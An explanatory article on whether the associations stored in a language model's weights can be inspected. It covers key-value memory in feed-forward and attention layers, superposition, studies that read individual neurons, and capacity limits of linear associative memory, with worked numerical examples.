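# Can the associations stored in a language model be inspected? Key-value memory, superposition and the recovery of stored content

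## What is an associative memory, and where does a language model have one?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given "The capital of France is", it produces "Paris". The model learned this fact during training, which stored it in the weights, the billions of numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs. None of these numbers is labelled. One way to explain how they can hold a fact is to treat the weights as an associative memory, a store in which a cue retrieves another item. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea from psychology, with the example of a traveller who saw the Eiffel Tower in Paris and later recalls the tower when somebody mentions the city.

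An association is a stored link between a cue, called the key, and what the cue recalls, called the value. In a neural network, keys and values are vectors (lists of numbers), and a matrix (a table of numbers) links them. Whether a person can read the pairs out of a trained model depends on what happens when many pairs share one matrix, and the difficulty already appears with two pairs.

### Two pairs in one matrix

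Suppose a memory has to hold France with Paris and Japan with Tokyo. Give each country a key with two entries and each city a value with three:

$$k_{\text{France}}=(0.6,\ 0.8),\quad k_{\text{Japan}}=(-0.8,\ 0.6),\quad v_{\text{Paris}}=(1,0,1),\quad v_{\text{Tokyo}}=(0,1,1)$$

Both keys have length 1, and they are orthogonal: multiplying them entry by entry and adding up gives −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. That sum is their inner product, and it measures how much two vectors overlap. The simplest way to store a pair is to form its outer product, the table of every entry of the value times every entry of the key. A linear associative memory is the sum of these tables:

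$$W = v_{\text{Paris}}k_{\text{France}}^{\top}+v_{\text{Tokyo}}k_{\text{Japan}}^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\0&0\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\-0.8&0.6\\-0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\-0.8&0.6\\-0.2&1.4\end{pmatrix}$$

To retrieve a value, we multiply the matrix by its key. For France, the three rows give 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, −0.48 + 0.48 = 0 and −0.12 + 1.12 = 1. The result, (1, 0, 1), is exactly the vector for Paris, and the key for Japan returns Tokyo exactly too. But even in this small matrix, the bottom row can't be read by inspection. Its entry of 1.4 is the sum of 0.8 from France and 0.6 from Japan, and we can't recover those two contributions from the sum alone.

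Now let the keys overlap a little. Move Japan's key to (−0.6, 0.8), which still has length 1 but has an inner product of 0.28 with the key for France, and build the matrix again. The key for France now retrieves

$$W k_{\text{France}} = 1\cdot v_{\text{Paris}} + 0.28\cdot v_{\text{Tokyo}} = (1,\ 0.28,\ 1.28)$$

The unwanted 0.28 of Tokyo is crosstalk, the contribution of other stored items to the result when one item is retrieved. Crosstalk does no harm here if we have a codebook, a list of the candidate values with their names. The noisy result has an inner product of 2.28 with Paris and 1.56 with Tokyo, so Paris is identified as the stored value. *Optimizing Large Language Models with Chained LMOs* (2026) uses this as its general criterion, counting recall as correct when the right value scores higher than every other candidate, even if the retrieved value is not exact. The new bottom row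 is (0, 1.6), where the zero is the sum of 0.6 and −0.6 from the two stored pairs.

Crosstalk comes from both the overlap between keys and this way of storing them. A different matrix could recall both capitals exactly, up to rounding, from the same two keys. It would pair Paris with the vector (0.83, 0.63), which is orthogonal to Japan's new key, and Tokyo with a vector orthogonal to the key for Paris. But that matrix would be harder to read, because the vector stored with Paris would no longer be the key that retrieves it.

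Real keys have hundreds or thousands of entries, and vectors with that many entries overlap little even when chosen at random. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard result that random vectors with *d* entries, scaled to length of about 1, have inner products of order 1/√*d*, or roughly 0.01 for ten thousand entries. The paper also proves that training can produce outer products. If the input and output vectors stay fixed and gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adjusts only the matrix between them, the trained matrix equals a multiple of its random starting point plus a weighted sum of outer products of output and input vectors. This is an idealised case, because real models learn all their parts at once.

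Kohonen's *Correlation Matrix Memories* (1972) describes the same sum of outer products, shows that recall is perfect when the keys are orthogonal, and calls the interference that otherwise occurs "crosstalk". It reworks earlier associative devices by Steinbuch and by Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins. In a simulation with 140 input elements and 4,000 randomly wired memory elements, Kohonen superimposed two patterns and recovered most of each from a key that resembled it. Anderson's *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory* (1972) reaches a similar model from biology, in which connections between neurons change in proportion to the product of the activity at their two ends. Hopfield's *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982) points out that in linear memories of this type, a cue that is 60% one key and 40% another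 returns a 60/40 blend of the two values, which is generally meaningless. Hopfield's network instead uses on/off units that update one another until they settle into one stored memory, so it can complete a fragment such as "& Wannier, (1941)" to the full reference. With *N* units, it held about 0.15*N* random patterns before recall errors became severe.

### Inside a transformer

Today's language models are transformers, stacks of identical blocks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them in the way that most later work on reading such models has adopted. Each token position has a vector, the residual stream, with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that word or fragment. Every layer reads from the residual stream through a matrix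 and adds its output back. At the end, another matrix, the unembedding, turns the accumulated vector into a score for each possible next token. Rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would not change anything the model does. The stream's individual coordinates therefore have no meaning of their own, and a key or a value has to be a direction.

Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions, followed by a feed-forward layer, which works on each position separately. The feed-forward layer (the literature also calls it the MLP) multiplies the incoming vector *x* by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function *f* to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Written out by hidden unit, or neuron, the computation is

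$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} f(k_i\cdot x)\,v_i$$

Neuron *i* compares the input with its own input vector $k_i$, turns the match into an activation, and adds its output vector $v_i$ scaled by that activation. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries. The layer resembles a memory of keys and values, and *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) notes that the inventors of the transformer had already remarked on the resemblance. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) developed that remark into a programme of experiments.

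The function *f* makes the difference from Kohonen's matrix. Take the two overlapping keys from above, give each its own neuron, and let *f* subtract 0.3 from the match and replace anything negative by zero. Presented with France, the France neuron has activation 0.7, and the Japan neuron, whose match was only 0.28, has activation 0. The output is 0.7 times Paris with no trace of Tokyo. Many recent models use a gated version of the layer, in which a second match multiplies the first:

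$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} (g_i\cdot x)\,f(k_i\cdot x)\,v_i$$

A neuron of this type has two input vectors instead of one, and because the gate $g_i\cdot x$ can be negative, it can also add a negative multiple of its output vector. The term "the key of a neuron" is therefore less precise here than in the plain layer.

Attention is also an associative memory, but its associations last only for the current text. For every earlier token in the text, the layer computes a key and a value from the residual stream. The current position supplies a query *q*. The layer takes the exponential of each key's scaled inner product with the query, divides by the total so that the weights add up to 1, and returns the weighted sum of the values. Zhong and colleagues show that, apart from the division, this is again a sum of outer products multiplied by a cue, once a function φ has mapped the keys and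 queries into an infinite-dimensional space where their inner products equal those exponentials. *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory* (2026), which treats the text as a distribution over tokens, describes attention as formally equivalent to a Hopfield-type update.

The pairs that attention builds in this way sit in a temporary store, the key-value cache, and disappear when the model has finished with the text. The pairs in the feed-forward matrices are learned in training and normally don't change afterwards. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, attention links the first name and surname of a stranger just mentioned in the text, while the feed-forward layers supply a celebrity's name. Jia, Li and colleagues (2026), in the survey *The AI Hippocampus*, describe this distinction as one between short-term and long-term memory.

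Attention layers can store lasting associations as well as feed-forward layers, because they compute their keys, queries and values with weight matrices. Bietti and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on strings of characters in which most transitions followed fixed statistics taken from Shakespeare, while a few "trigger" characters had a successor that changed from one string to the next. A model can store the fixed transitions in its weights, but it can get the changing ones only from the current string. After a changing successor had appeared once, the models predicted it with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same throughout training and 95% when they varied, compared with around 55% for one-layer models. With constant triggers, the attention head responsible responded only to the characters that had been triggers in training, so the attention weights had stored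 which characters those were. Jia and colleagues list two competing hypotheses in the literature, one that knowledge is mainly in feed-forward layers and another that attention holds the larger part. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) proposes that attention identifies the sequence and passes that information to feed-forward layers, which store the memories.

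### Two things called superposition

The word "superposition" covers two different obstacles to reading a model, and the difference decides which tool can help.

Superposition can occur in a network's activations, the vectors that run through it. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, usually as a direction, such as the text being in French or mentioning a capital city. A space with *n* dimensions has at most *n* orthogonal directions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) defines superposition as a layer of dimension *n* linearly representing many more than *n* features. In a plane, for instance, three features can point 120 degrees apart. This works if features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once, so that their interference stays small enough for a nonlinear function to filter out. Small networks trained to show the effect do arrange their features this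 way, often as the corners of a regular polygon.

Superposition in weights means that many associations are added together in one matrix, so no single entry or neuron belongs to just one of them. The 1.4 in the example above is a case of this, and it arose with orthogonal keys, so a matrix can be in superposition even when its keys are not. Features can also be in superposition before the weights are, since three features can share a plane before any matrix has stored an association involving them. Trained models usually have both kinds, and superposition among features worsens crosstalk because features that share too few dimensions produce overlapping keys.

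The standard remedy for superposition in activations is a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) cautions that this decomposes the activations but does not remove superposition from the network itself. The dictionary supplies candidate keys and values, but not which key the matrix links to which value. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a feature in a language model whose intended connections and interference overlap in size, so looking for the strongest links may not be enough to identify the pairs. Parameter decomposition works on the weights directly. The version in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) looks for simple components that add up to the original matrices, with only a few needed for any one input. In its simplest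 test case, each component is a single outer product, the form in which Kohonen wrote his pairs.

### Three tests of inspection

"Reading the memory" can mean three tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. In querying, the investigator already has a key and retrieves its value. In listing, the investigator finds the key-value pairs without knowing them beforehand. In a causal check, the investigator changes one pair and tests whether the matching behaviour changes and nothing else does.

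The multiplication that turned France into Paris was a query. Bietti and colleagues queried their models throughout training. They knew which pairs each matrix needed to store for the model to solve the task, and they measured how soon the matrix returned them. Each query requires a key, so this method reveals only the associations whose keys the investigator thinks to try.

Even when a matrix returns the right value for every stored key, the matrix alone is not enough to identify the stored pairs, because infinitely many sets of pairs produce the same matrix. For example, the columns of the first matrix above, (0.6, −0.8, −0.2) and (0.8, 0.6, 1.4), are the values it retrieves for the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1). These keys are orthogonal, recall is perfect, and the outer products of the two pairs add up to exactly the same matrix, yet neither column is the vector for a city. The stored pairs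 can be recovered, up to their signs, if the keys are orthogonal, the values are also orthogonal, and every pair has a different strength. In that case, the singular value decomposition, a factorisation that any numerical package computes, returns them. If the strengths are equal, the decomposition no longer determines the pairs uniquely.

Otherwise, listing the stored associations requires outside help, and the best help available is a codebook that gives names to the keys and values. Elhage and colleagues could use the model's vocabulary as a codebook because they studied transformers with a single attention layer and no feed-forward layers, in which every path through the model begins and ends at a token. They multiplied the matrices together to produce tables with tokens labelling both the rows and the columns. For each attention head, one table shows which earlier token the current token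 attends to, and another shows which next tokens become more likely as a result. Together, the tables yield three-token patterns called skip-trigrams. By searching for large entries, the researchers found associations they had not needed to guess beforehand. For example, when "Israel" appears earlier in the text and the current token is "K", the model is more likely to predict "nes", as in "Knesset". With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has some 2.5 billion entries. The researchers compare their understanding of the model to that of a large database, where they know what a query means but nobody can hold the contents in mind. Deep inside a larger model, the keys and values are directions without names, so somebody must first make a dictionary for them.

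In the same models, a pattern that can be listed may not be a separate part that can be changed. A head that makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in", and "bay" after "keep … at", also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. This happens because the head combines two tables. In one, both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and in the other, "keep" makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely. Deleting "keep … at mind" means weakening one of two entries, each of which is also used for a correct phrase. An entry's effect also varies with the rest of the text, because attention weights add up to 1 and a strong match elsewhere takes weight away from "keep".

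We can test the two-pair memory causally by adding $(v_{\text{Lyon}}-v_{\text{Paris}})k_{\text{France}}^{\top}$ to the matrix to replace Paris with Lyon. With orthogonal keys, France now retrieves Lyon and Japan still retrieves Tokyo. With the overlapping keys, 28% of the change also appears in the answer for Japan. Researchers have made similar edits in real models, and *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026) cites them as evidence that factual associations are located in feed-forward weights and can be modified there.

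Editing a pair requires knowing its key but none of the other pairs, so a successful edit does not help to list what a matrix stores. Nor does it prove that the old pair was stored where the edit was made. For example, adding the outer product of the vectors for Lyon and France to a matrix of zeros makes a query for France return Lyon, although the matrix held nothing about France before the edit. Similarly, a query that returns the correct value does not show that the model relies on the matrix queried. Elhage and colleagues observe that one attention head can make another's contribution redundant. If two components supply the same fact, erasing it from one of them may not change the model's output.

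## Can single neurons be read as key-value pairs?

Each neuron in a feed-forward layer has an input vector and an output vector, which seem to form a key-value pair. If each neuron stored one association, an investigator could list a layer's contents by reading its neurons one at a time. To read a neuron's key, the investigator collects the texts that activate the neuron most and names what they have in common. To read its value, the investigator multiplies the output vector by the unembedding matrix and looks at the tokens with the highest scores.

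### Reading the key from texts

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* applied this method to a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on over 100 million tokens of Wikipedia articles. Each layer has 4,096 neurons, or 65,536 in all, and the researchers picked ten at random from each layer. They ran the model on every prefix of every training sentence ("I", "I love", "I love dogs") and recorded how strongly each neuron activated. For each neuron, a graduate student in language processing read the 25 prefixes with the highest activations and looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of them.

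The students found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the texts fitted at least one pattern. A neuron in the first layer responded to texts ending in "substitutes", one in layer 6 to military texts ending in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 to texts about television shows. Shallow patterns, such as a shared last word, dominated up to layer 9, and shared topics became more common from layer 10. In a separate test on 1,600 neurons, deleting the last token of a text changed the activation less in the upper layers than in the lower ones, which fits the shift from shallow patterns to topics in the students' labels.

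The result is weaker evidence for stored pairs than it may seem. Each neuron had only one annotator, and the researchers did not repeat the exercise with random directions in place of the keys, so we don't know how often people would find patterns in the top texts for a random direction. *MemoryLLM* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) raises two further objections. The method requires running a large body of text through the model and sorting the results by hand. It also has no defined set of queries, because the input to a feed-forward layer mixes the current token with whatever attention has added from the context. A pattern such as "television shows" is therefore a person's summary of some inputs that match the key, rather than the key itself.

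### Reading the value from the vocabulary

The vocabulary provides a codebook for values. Let $e_w$ be the unembedding vector of token *w*, *x* the residual stream, and *m* the neuron's activation. If the model made its prediction immediately after this neuron had added its output *v*, the probability of *w* would be

$$p(w)\ \propto\ \exp(e_w\cdot x)\,\exp(m\,e_w\cdot v)$$

The neuron multiplies each token's weight by the second factor. A product $m\,e_w\cdot v$ of 0.7 roughly doubles the weight, and a negative product reduces it. For a positive activation, the ranking of tokens by $e_w\cdot v$ is the same for every input, so we can read it from the model's weights alone. But the calculation skips all later layers and assumes that a middle layer uses the same directions for tokens as the last one.

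If a neuron stores a key-value pair, its value should predict what follows the texts that match its key. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* tested this for every neuron in the Wikipedia model by comparing the value's top token with the word that followed the text that activated the neuron most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but from layer 11 the match rate rose to at most 3.5%. The rate expected by chance is 0.0004%, given the vocabulary of about 270,000 tokens, so keys and values in the upper layers are linked, but few neurons pass this strict test.

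The researchers then picked the 100 neurons whose values put the most probability on a single token, nearly all of them in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of these, the top token was the next word in at least one of the 50 texts that activated the neuron most. The best printed example is a neuron in layer 15 whose top token, "part", came next in 92% of its 50 texts, as in "owing in large part". Other examples complete "ship of the line" and "twenty days in jail". These pairs are readable, but they link a phrase to its ending, and none of the printed examples links a person or place to a fact about it.

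One reason for the low agreement is that values tend to promote groups of tokens. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) had annotators look for themes in the top 30 tokens of each value, using 160 values from the Wikipedia model and 120 from the 12-layer GPT-2. One GPT-2 value promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". In the Wikipedia model, 55.1% of the top tokens belonged to a theme that the annotators could name, compared with 22.7% for random vectors. For GPT-2, the figures were about 37% and 16%. The random vectors are a control for how much order people find in arbitrary lists. In the Wikipedia model, the only "themes" in the random lists were names, which make up a large part of its vocabulary.

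These themes appeared in all layers, unlike the earlier agreement between keys and values. Finding them took 8.5 minutes per value on average, so one person would need more than 9,000 hours to read all 65,536 values in the Wikipedia model.

Geva and colleagues also tested whether their reading of the values predicted the model's behaviour. They chose ten GPT-2 values that promoted words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed the activations of those neurons at 3 whatever the input. On 1,225 prompts that tend to produce very toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. The model also got somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. The experiment confirms that these values push the text in the direction their top tokens suggest. It does not test whether each value is paired with the key it appears to have, because fixing the activation bypasses the key.

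### Neurons for facts

Another approach starts from a known fact and searches for the neurons that matter to it. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in a blank in a sentence, and 27,738 facts such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland. Each fact came in several phrasings. For each phrasing, they scored every neuron with integrated gradients, a technique that raises the neuron's activation from zero to its normal level $\bar w$ and adds up the effect on *P*, the probability of the correct answer:

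$$\mathrm{Attr}(w)=\bar w\int_0^1\frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar w)}{\partial w}\,d\alpha \;=\; P(\bar w)-P(0)$$

The second equality follows from basic calculus, because only one activation varies. The score is how much the answer's probability would fall if this neuron alone were set to zero. Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth of the maximum in most phrasings of the fact, and called them knowledge neurons. They found 4.13 per fact on average, mostly in the top layers. The number is small partly because they adjusted the required share of phrasings for each relation until the average was between two and five.

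Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing the most strongly activated neurons instead reduced it by only 1.5%, so strong activation doesn't reliably show which neurons a prediction depends on. Some drop is expected from zeroing the knowledge neurons, though, because the method selects neurons whose removal lowers the probability. A more independent test measured their activation on sentences from the web with a word blanked out. The average was 0.485 when the sentence had contained both halves of the fact and the blank replaced the answer, but only 0.019 when the sentence mentioned just the first half.

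Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by subtracting the old answer's embedding from the knowledge neurons' output vectors and adding eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. Erasing a whole relation had a clearer effect. When they erased places of birth by setting the output vectors of 20 neurons to zero, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the right words) rose by 107% for that relation and by 1% for others. When they erased places of work in the same way, it rose by 141% for that relation and by 10% for others. Two facts of the same relation shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, about 30% of the neurons found for each, while facts of different relations shared almost none. So some of these neurons seem to belong to a relation, such as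 "born in", rather than to one person's birthplace.

The same search also finds neurons for things that are not facts. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied it to determiner-noun agreement in BERT ("those horses", not "that horses"). It found a singular neuron in 93% of the word pairs with "this" and 75% of those with "that", and a plural neuron in all pairs with "these" or "those". Silencing the plural neuron also made other plural words, such as "both" and "several", less likely, although the search had not used them. By the method's standards, grammatical number was as localised as a fact, and its neurons were in the same top layers as those for facts.

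Yet silencing the neurons flipped at most 5.2% of the model's choices between the right and wrong form. This is compatible with the large drops in probability that Dai and colleagues measured, because an answer whose probability falls by 29% from 0.60 still has a probability of 0.43 and may well remain the model's top choice. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and the data. They also found that silencing the plural neuron made "scattered" less likely. "Scattered rioting" is correct English, but "scattered" more often precedes a plural, so the neuron tracks which words occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

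Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store patterns of token expression rather than knowledge. Part of this dispute is about the word "knowledge". A statistical link between two words is still an association, and someone inspecting a model's memory would want to read it too. The low rate of changed answers matters more for inspection, because it means that the few neurons the search returns do not make up the whole stored pair.

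The neurons that attribution selects may not store facts at all. *Darkness Visible* (2026) repeated the attribution on 20 prompts in one layer with 3,072 neurons and took the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each prompt. On average, 7.3 of the 20 came from the same group of 27 neurons, compared with about 0.18 expected by chance. Eight of the 27 each appeared for at least 16 prompts, whereas neurons that stored facts should differ between prompts answered by "Paris" and by "Jupiter". Zeroing the top 20 raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points, apparently because these neurons promote function words and suppress a fact that attention has already supplied. The preprint concludes that the neurons route information and that the attribution method confuses influence with storage. The sample is small, and lists of 20 can include neurons with much lower scores than the four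 or so that Dai and colleagues kept. But any method that selects neurons by their effect on the answer risks the same confusion.

Recent evidence also supports the existence of specialised neurons. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looked for neurons that respond consistently to different prompts about one entity, and found candidates in the early layers of seven models. The results were clearest in Qwen2.5-7B, where such neurons also responded to aliases, misspellings and names in other languages. Activating an entity's neuron at a placeholder word could restore the model's access to facts about that entity, and activating another entity's neuron was less effective. The causal evidence was weaker in the other six models. Even in the best case, such a neuron would be closer to an address than to a key-value pair, because it identifies the entity but the model must still retrieve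 the facts about it from elsewhere.

### Several patterns in one neuron

The annotators saw only the 25 texts that activated each neuron most strongly, which gives a narrow view of what the neuron does. In the Wikipedia model, between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active on a typical text. An average neuron must therefore be active on the same share of texts, which comes to at least ten million positions in the training data.

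Even those 25 texts often share more than one pattern. One neuron in layer 5 responded to texts ending in "press", and its list included texts about players pressing a button, texts about press conferences, and a text about "news" that did not contain the word "press". If one neuron responds to several patterns, an investigator has to separate them before reading either the key or the value.

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, do this using the weights and the vocabulary. They observe that an output vector with one clear theme gives extreme scores to a few tokens and near-average scores to the rest. Kurtosis measures this pattern. For token scores *z* with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is the average of $((z-\mu)/\sigma)^4$, minus 3 so that a bell curve scores zero. Earlier work had identified single-concept neurons in two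 models. The median of these neurons had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in one model and 95% in the other.

Their method, ROTATE, looks for directions *v* close to a neuron's weight vector *w* that have a high kurtosis. It minimises

$$-\lambda\log\bigl(1+\mathrm{Kurt}(z)\bigr)+1-\cos(w,v)$$

where *z* holds the token scores of *v*, and λ sets the balance between the two aims. The search reflects *w* in a plane through the origin, which could turn it into any vector of the same length, so the cosine term is needed to keep *v* near the original. After finding one direction, the method masks the tokens that stood out in it and searches again, 50 times per weight vector. Avrahamy and colleagues call the results vocabulary channels. Finding them requires no text, although the researchers did use activating texts as well as top tokens to describe each channel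 in words.

The study tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Each neuron has two input vectors, one of which is the gate vector. For each channel in the gate vector, a language model wrote 40 texts that fitted the channel's description and 40 that did not. For 46–71% of the channels, depending on the layer, the neuron activated significantly more on the fitting texts. Chance would give 17–25%, and features from sparse autoencoders reached 33–49%. In a second test, a model judged which of five descriptions explained an activating text, and chose the right channel 49–60% of the time. The channels clearly describe something about the neurons, but a large share of the descriptions fail.

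The combined channel descriptions also fit moderate activations better than descriptions based on top-activating texts. On texts ranked between 100 and 500 for a neuron, the judge preferred them in 63–69% of comparisons. On the very top texts, they roughly tied with a simpler method that combines those texts with the neuron's top tokens.

Removing a channel from the gate vector brought the neuron's activation close to zero on the texts assigned to that channel and left it almost unchanged on the others. The drop is partly built in, because the researchers assigned each text to the channel that matched it best. That assignment does not guarantee that activation on the other texts would stay almost unchanged, so this result suggests that the channels are separate. On the output side, removing a channel cut the frequency of its tokens by 87–90% when the model described the output vector in words.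 Neither test measured whether the model's answer to a question changed.

Splitting a neuron in this way still doesn't produce pairs. Suppose its input vector is the sum of the keys for France and Japan, and its output vector is the sum of the values for Paris and Tokyo. Their outer product is

$$(v_{\text{Paris}}+v_{\text{Tokyo}})(k_{\text{France}}+k_{\text{Japan}})^{\top}$$

This contains four pairs, two of them false. Either country activates the neuron, which then promotes both cities. Avrahamy and colleagues make the same point about their channels. Different inputs activate different input channels, but all output channels contribute whenever the neuron is active. We can list what activates the neuron and what it promotes, but the neuron contains no record of which input belongs with which output. If the model answers correctly, other neurons must determine which city it outputs.

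### Many neurons in one output

When the outputs of several neurons are added, the top-scoring token can be one that none of them ranks first. Suppose one active neuron scores Tokyo at 1.0 and Paris at 0.9, while another scores Louvre at 1.0 and Paris at 0.9. Paris has the highest total, 1.8, but an investigator who looked up each neuron's top token would find only Tokyo and Louvre.

This is the normal case in the Wikipedia model. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* tested it on 4,000 new texts and found hundreds of active neurons per layer. In every layer, for at least 68% of the texts, the top token of the summed output was not the top token of any single neuron. When a neuron's top token did match the layer's, it was a common word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases, and the text had fewer than five tokens in 43%. The paper suggests that individual neurons may hold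 very common patterns, while other predictions need a combination of neurons.

The sum of the value vectors is harder to read than the single vectors. In the study by Geva and colleagues, 19.7% of the top tokens of whole-layer outputs in the Wikipedia model belonged to a theme other than stop words and punctuation, compared with 55.1% for single values. In GPT-2, the figures were 11.8% and 36.7%. But the model uses the sum, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

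The model then adds the layer's output to the residual stream, and the two combine in the same way. In the Wikipedia model, a feed-forward layer usually left the stream's top token unchanged. When the top token did change, the new one was rarely the token ranked first in the layer's own output, and more often one that neither the layer nor the stream had ranked first.

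## How many associations fit in a layer, and how much do they interfere?

When each association is spread across many neurons, all of a layer's associations share the same weights, so every retrieval includes interference (crosstalk) from the others. This crosstalk is easiest to calculate for a single matrix with random keys and values. In that case, the retrieved vector can be mostly noise and still match the correct value better than any other candidate.

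### Noise in the vector and noise in the scores

Suppose a matrix stores *N* pairs as a sum of outer products, and every key and value is a random vector of length 1 with *d* entries. Multiplying the matrix by key *i* gives

$$Wk_i = v_i+\sum_{j\neq i}(k_j\cdot k_i)\,v_j$$

The first term is the right value, and the sum is the crosstalk. Random unit vectors have inner products of about 1/√*d*, so each unwanted value in the sum has about that length. Because these values point in random directions, their squared lengths add up, and the crosstalk has a total length of about √(*N*/*d*).

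To identify the value, we take the inner product of this noisy vector with each candidate in the codebook. The other stored pairs add the following noise to the score of a wrong candidate $v_m$:

$$\sum_{j\neq i,m}(k_j\cdot k_i)(v_j\cdot v_m)$$

Each term is the product of two numbers of typical size 1/√*d*, so it is about 1/*d*, and *N* such terms with random signs add up to about √*N*/*d*. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) obtains the same figure for Gaussian vectors. The noise in a score is thus √*d* times smaller than the noise in the vector, because the vector's noise spreads over *d* dimensions and a candidate's score includes only the part along that candidate's direction. The overlap between the candidate and the right value adds about 1/√*d*, and so does the overlap between their keys. These two contributions matter only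 when *N* is not much larger than *d*.

For *d* = 1,000, the formulas give these figures. The right value has length 1 and a score of about 1 in every row.

| Pairs stored | Length of the noise | Crosstalk in one score | Best wrong score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.03 | about 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.2 | 0.10 | about 0.4 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.32 | about 1.4 |

With 1,000 pairs, the noise is as long as the right value, but every wrong candidate scores far below the right one. With 10,000 pairs, the right value makes up only one eleventh of the vector's squared length but still scores highest. With 100,000 pairs, the best wrong candidate usually scores higher than the right one, though typically only about 80 of the 100,000 candidates do.

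We can therefore still retrieve a value when many associations are superposed, if we have a codebook of the candidate values. Without one, we would have only the retrieved vector, which with 10,000 pairs is mostly a mixture of other values.

If we also had a codebook for the keys, we could list the stored pairs. With 1,000 pairs, we would score all million combinations of a key and a value. The stored pairs would score about 1, and none of the others would score much above 0.3. So superposition of random pairs does not by itself prevent us from listing them. We can't do this for a real feed-forward layer because nobody has a complete list of its keys.

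### How many pairs one matrix can hold

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, count a pair as stored if its value scores higher than every other value in the list. Their keys and values are random points on the unit sphere, and no two keys share a value. They prove that a matrix with *d* rows and *d* columns can then almost certainly store *N* pairs if *d*² exceeds *N* times some power of log *N*. The number of pairs the matrix can store therefore grows almost in proportion to its number of entries. The plain sum of outer products achieves this, and one step of gradient descent on a suitable loss produces it.

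This capacity depends on letting the keys overlap. Orthogonal keys would cause no crosstalk, but a space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 of them. The capacity also depends on each key having its own value. Nichani and colleagues note that the capacity of a matrix can otherwise fall to about *d*.

Two papers that first appeared in May 2026 determined the constant. For random Gaussian keys and values, the critical size is

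$$d^2 = 2N\ln N$$

The logarithm appears because the right value must outscore every other candidate. The largest of *N* normally distributed scores with a spread of √*N*/*d* is about √(2 ln *N*) times that spread. Setting this maximum equal to the right value's score of 1 gives the formula. This is a rough argument, and both papers at first only conjectured the constant. Barnfield and colleagues proved it in an August 2026 revision.

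Their proof that no larger number fits uses a contradiction. A matrix that retrieves every value must score $v_i$ above $v_j$ for each key $k_i$ and each wrong value $v_j$. When *d*² is too small, there are almost certainly weights $\lambda_{ij}$, none negative and not all zero, for which

$$\sum_{i\neq j}\lambda_{ij}\,(v_i-v_j)\,k_i^{\top}=0$$

For any matrix, the same weighted sum of score differences must then be zero. But if a matrix retrieved every value, all the differences would be positive, and so would their weighted sum. Therefore, no matrix can retrieve every value.

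The plain sum of outer products needs a larger matrix. Barnfield and colleagues prove that it works when *d*² is more than 8*N* ln *N*, and state without proof that this constant cannot be improved. The gap arises because the right value's score also fluctuates, so a few keys whose right value happens to score low fail long before a typical key does. The construction in the proof for the constant 2 repairs these failures. It stores all pairs as a plain sum in most of the coordinates, finds the keys whose right value wins narrowly or loses, and adds extra outer products for those keys in a small block of reserved coordinates.

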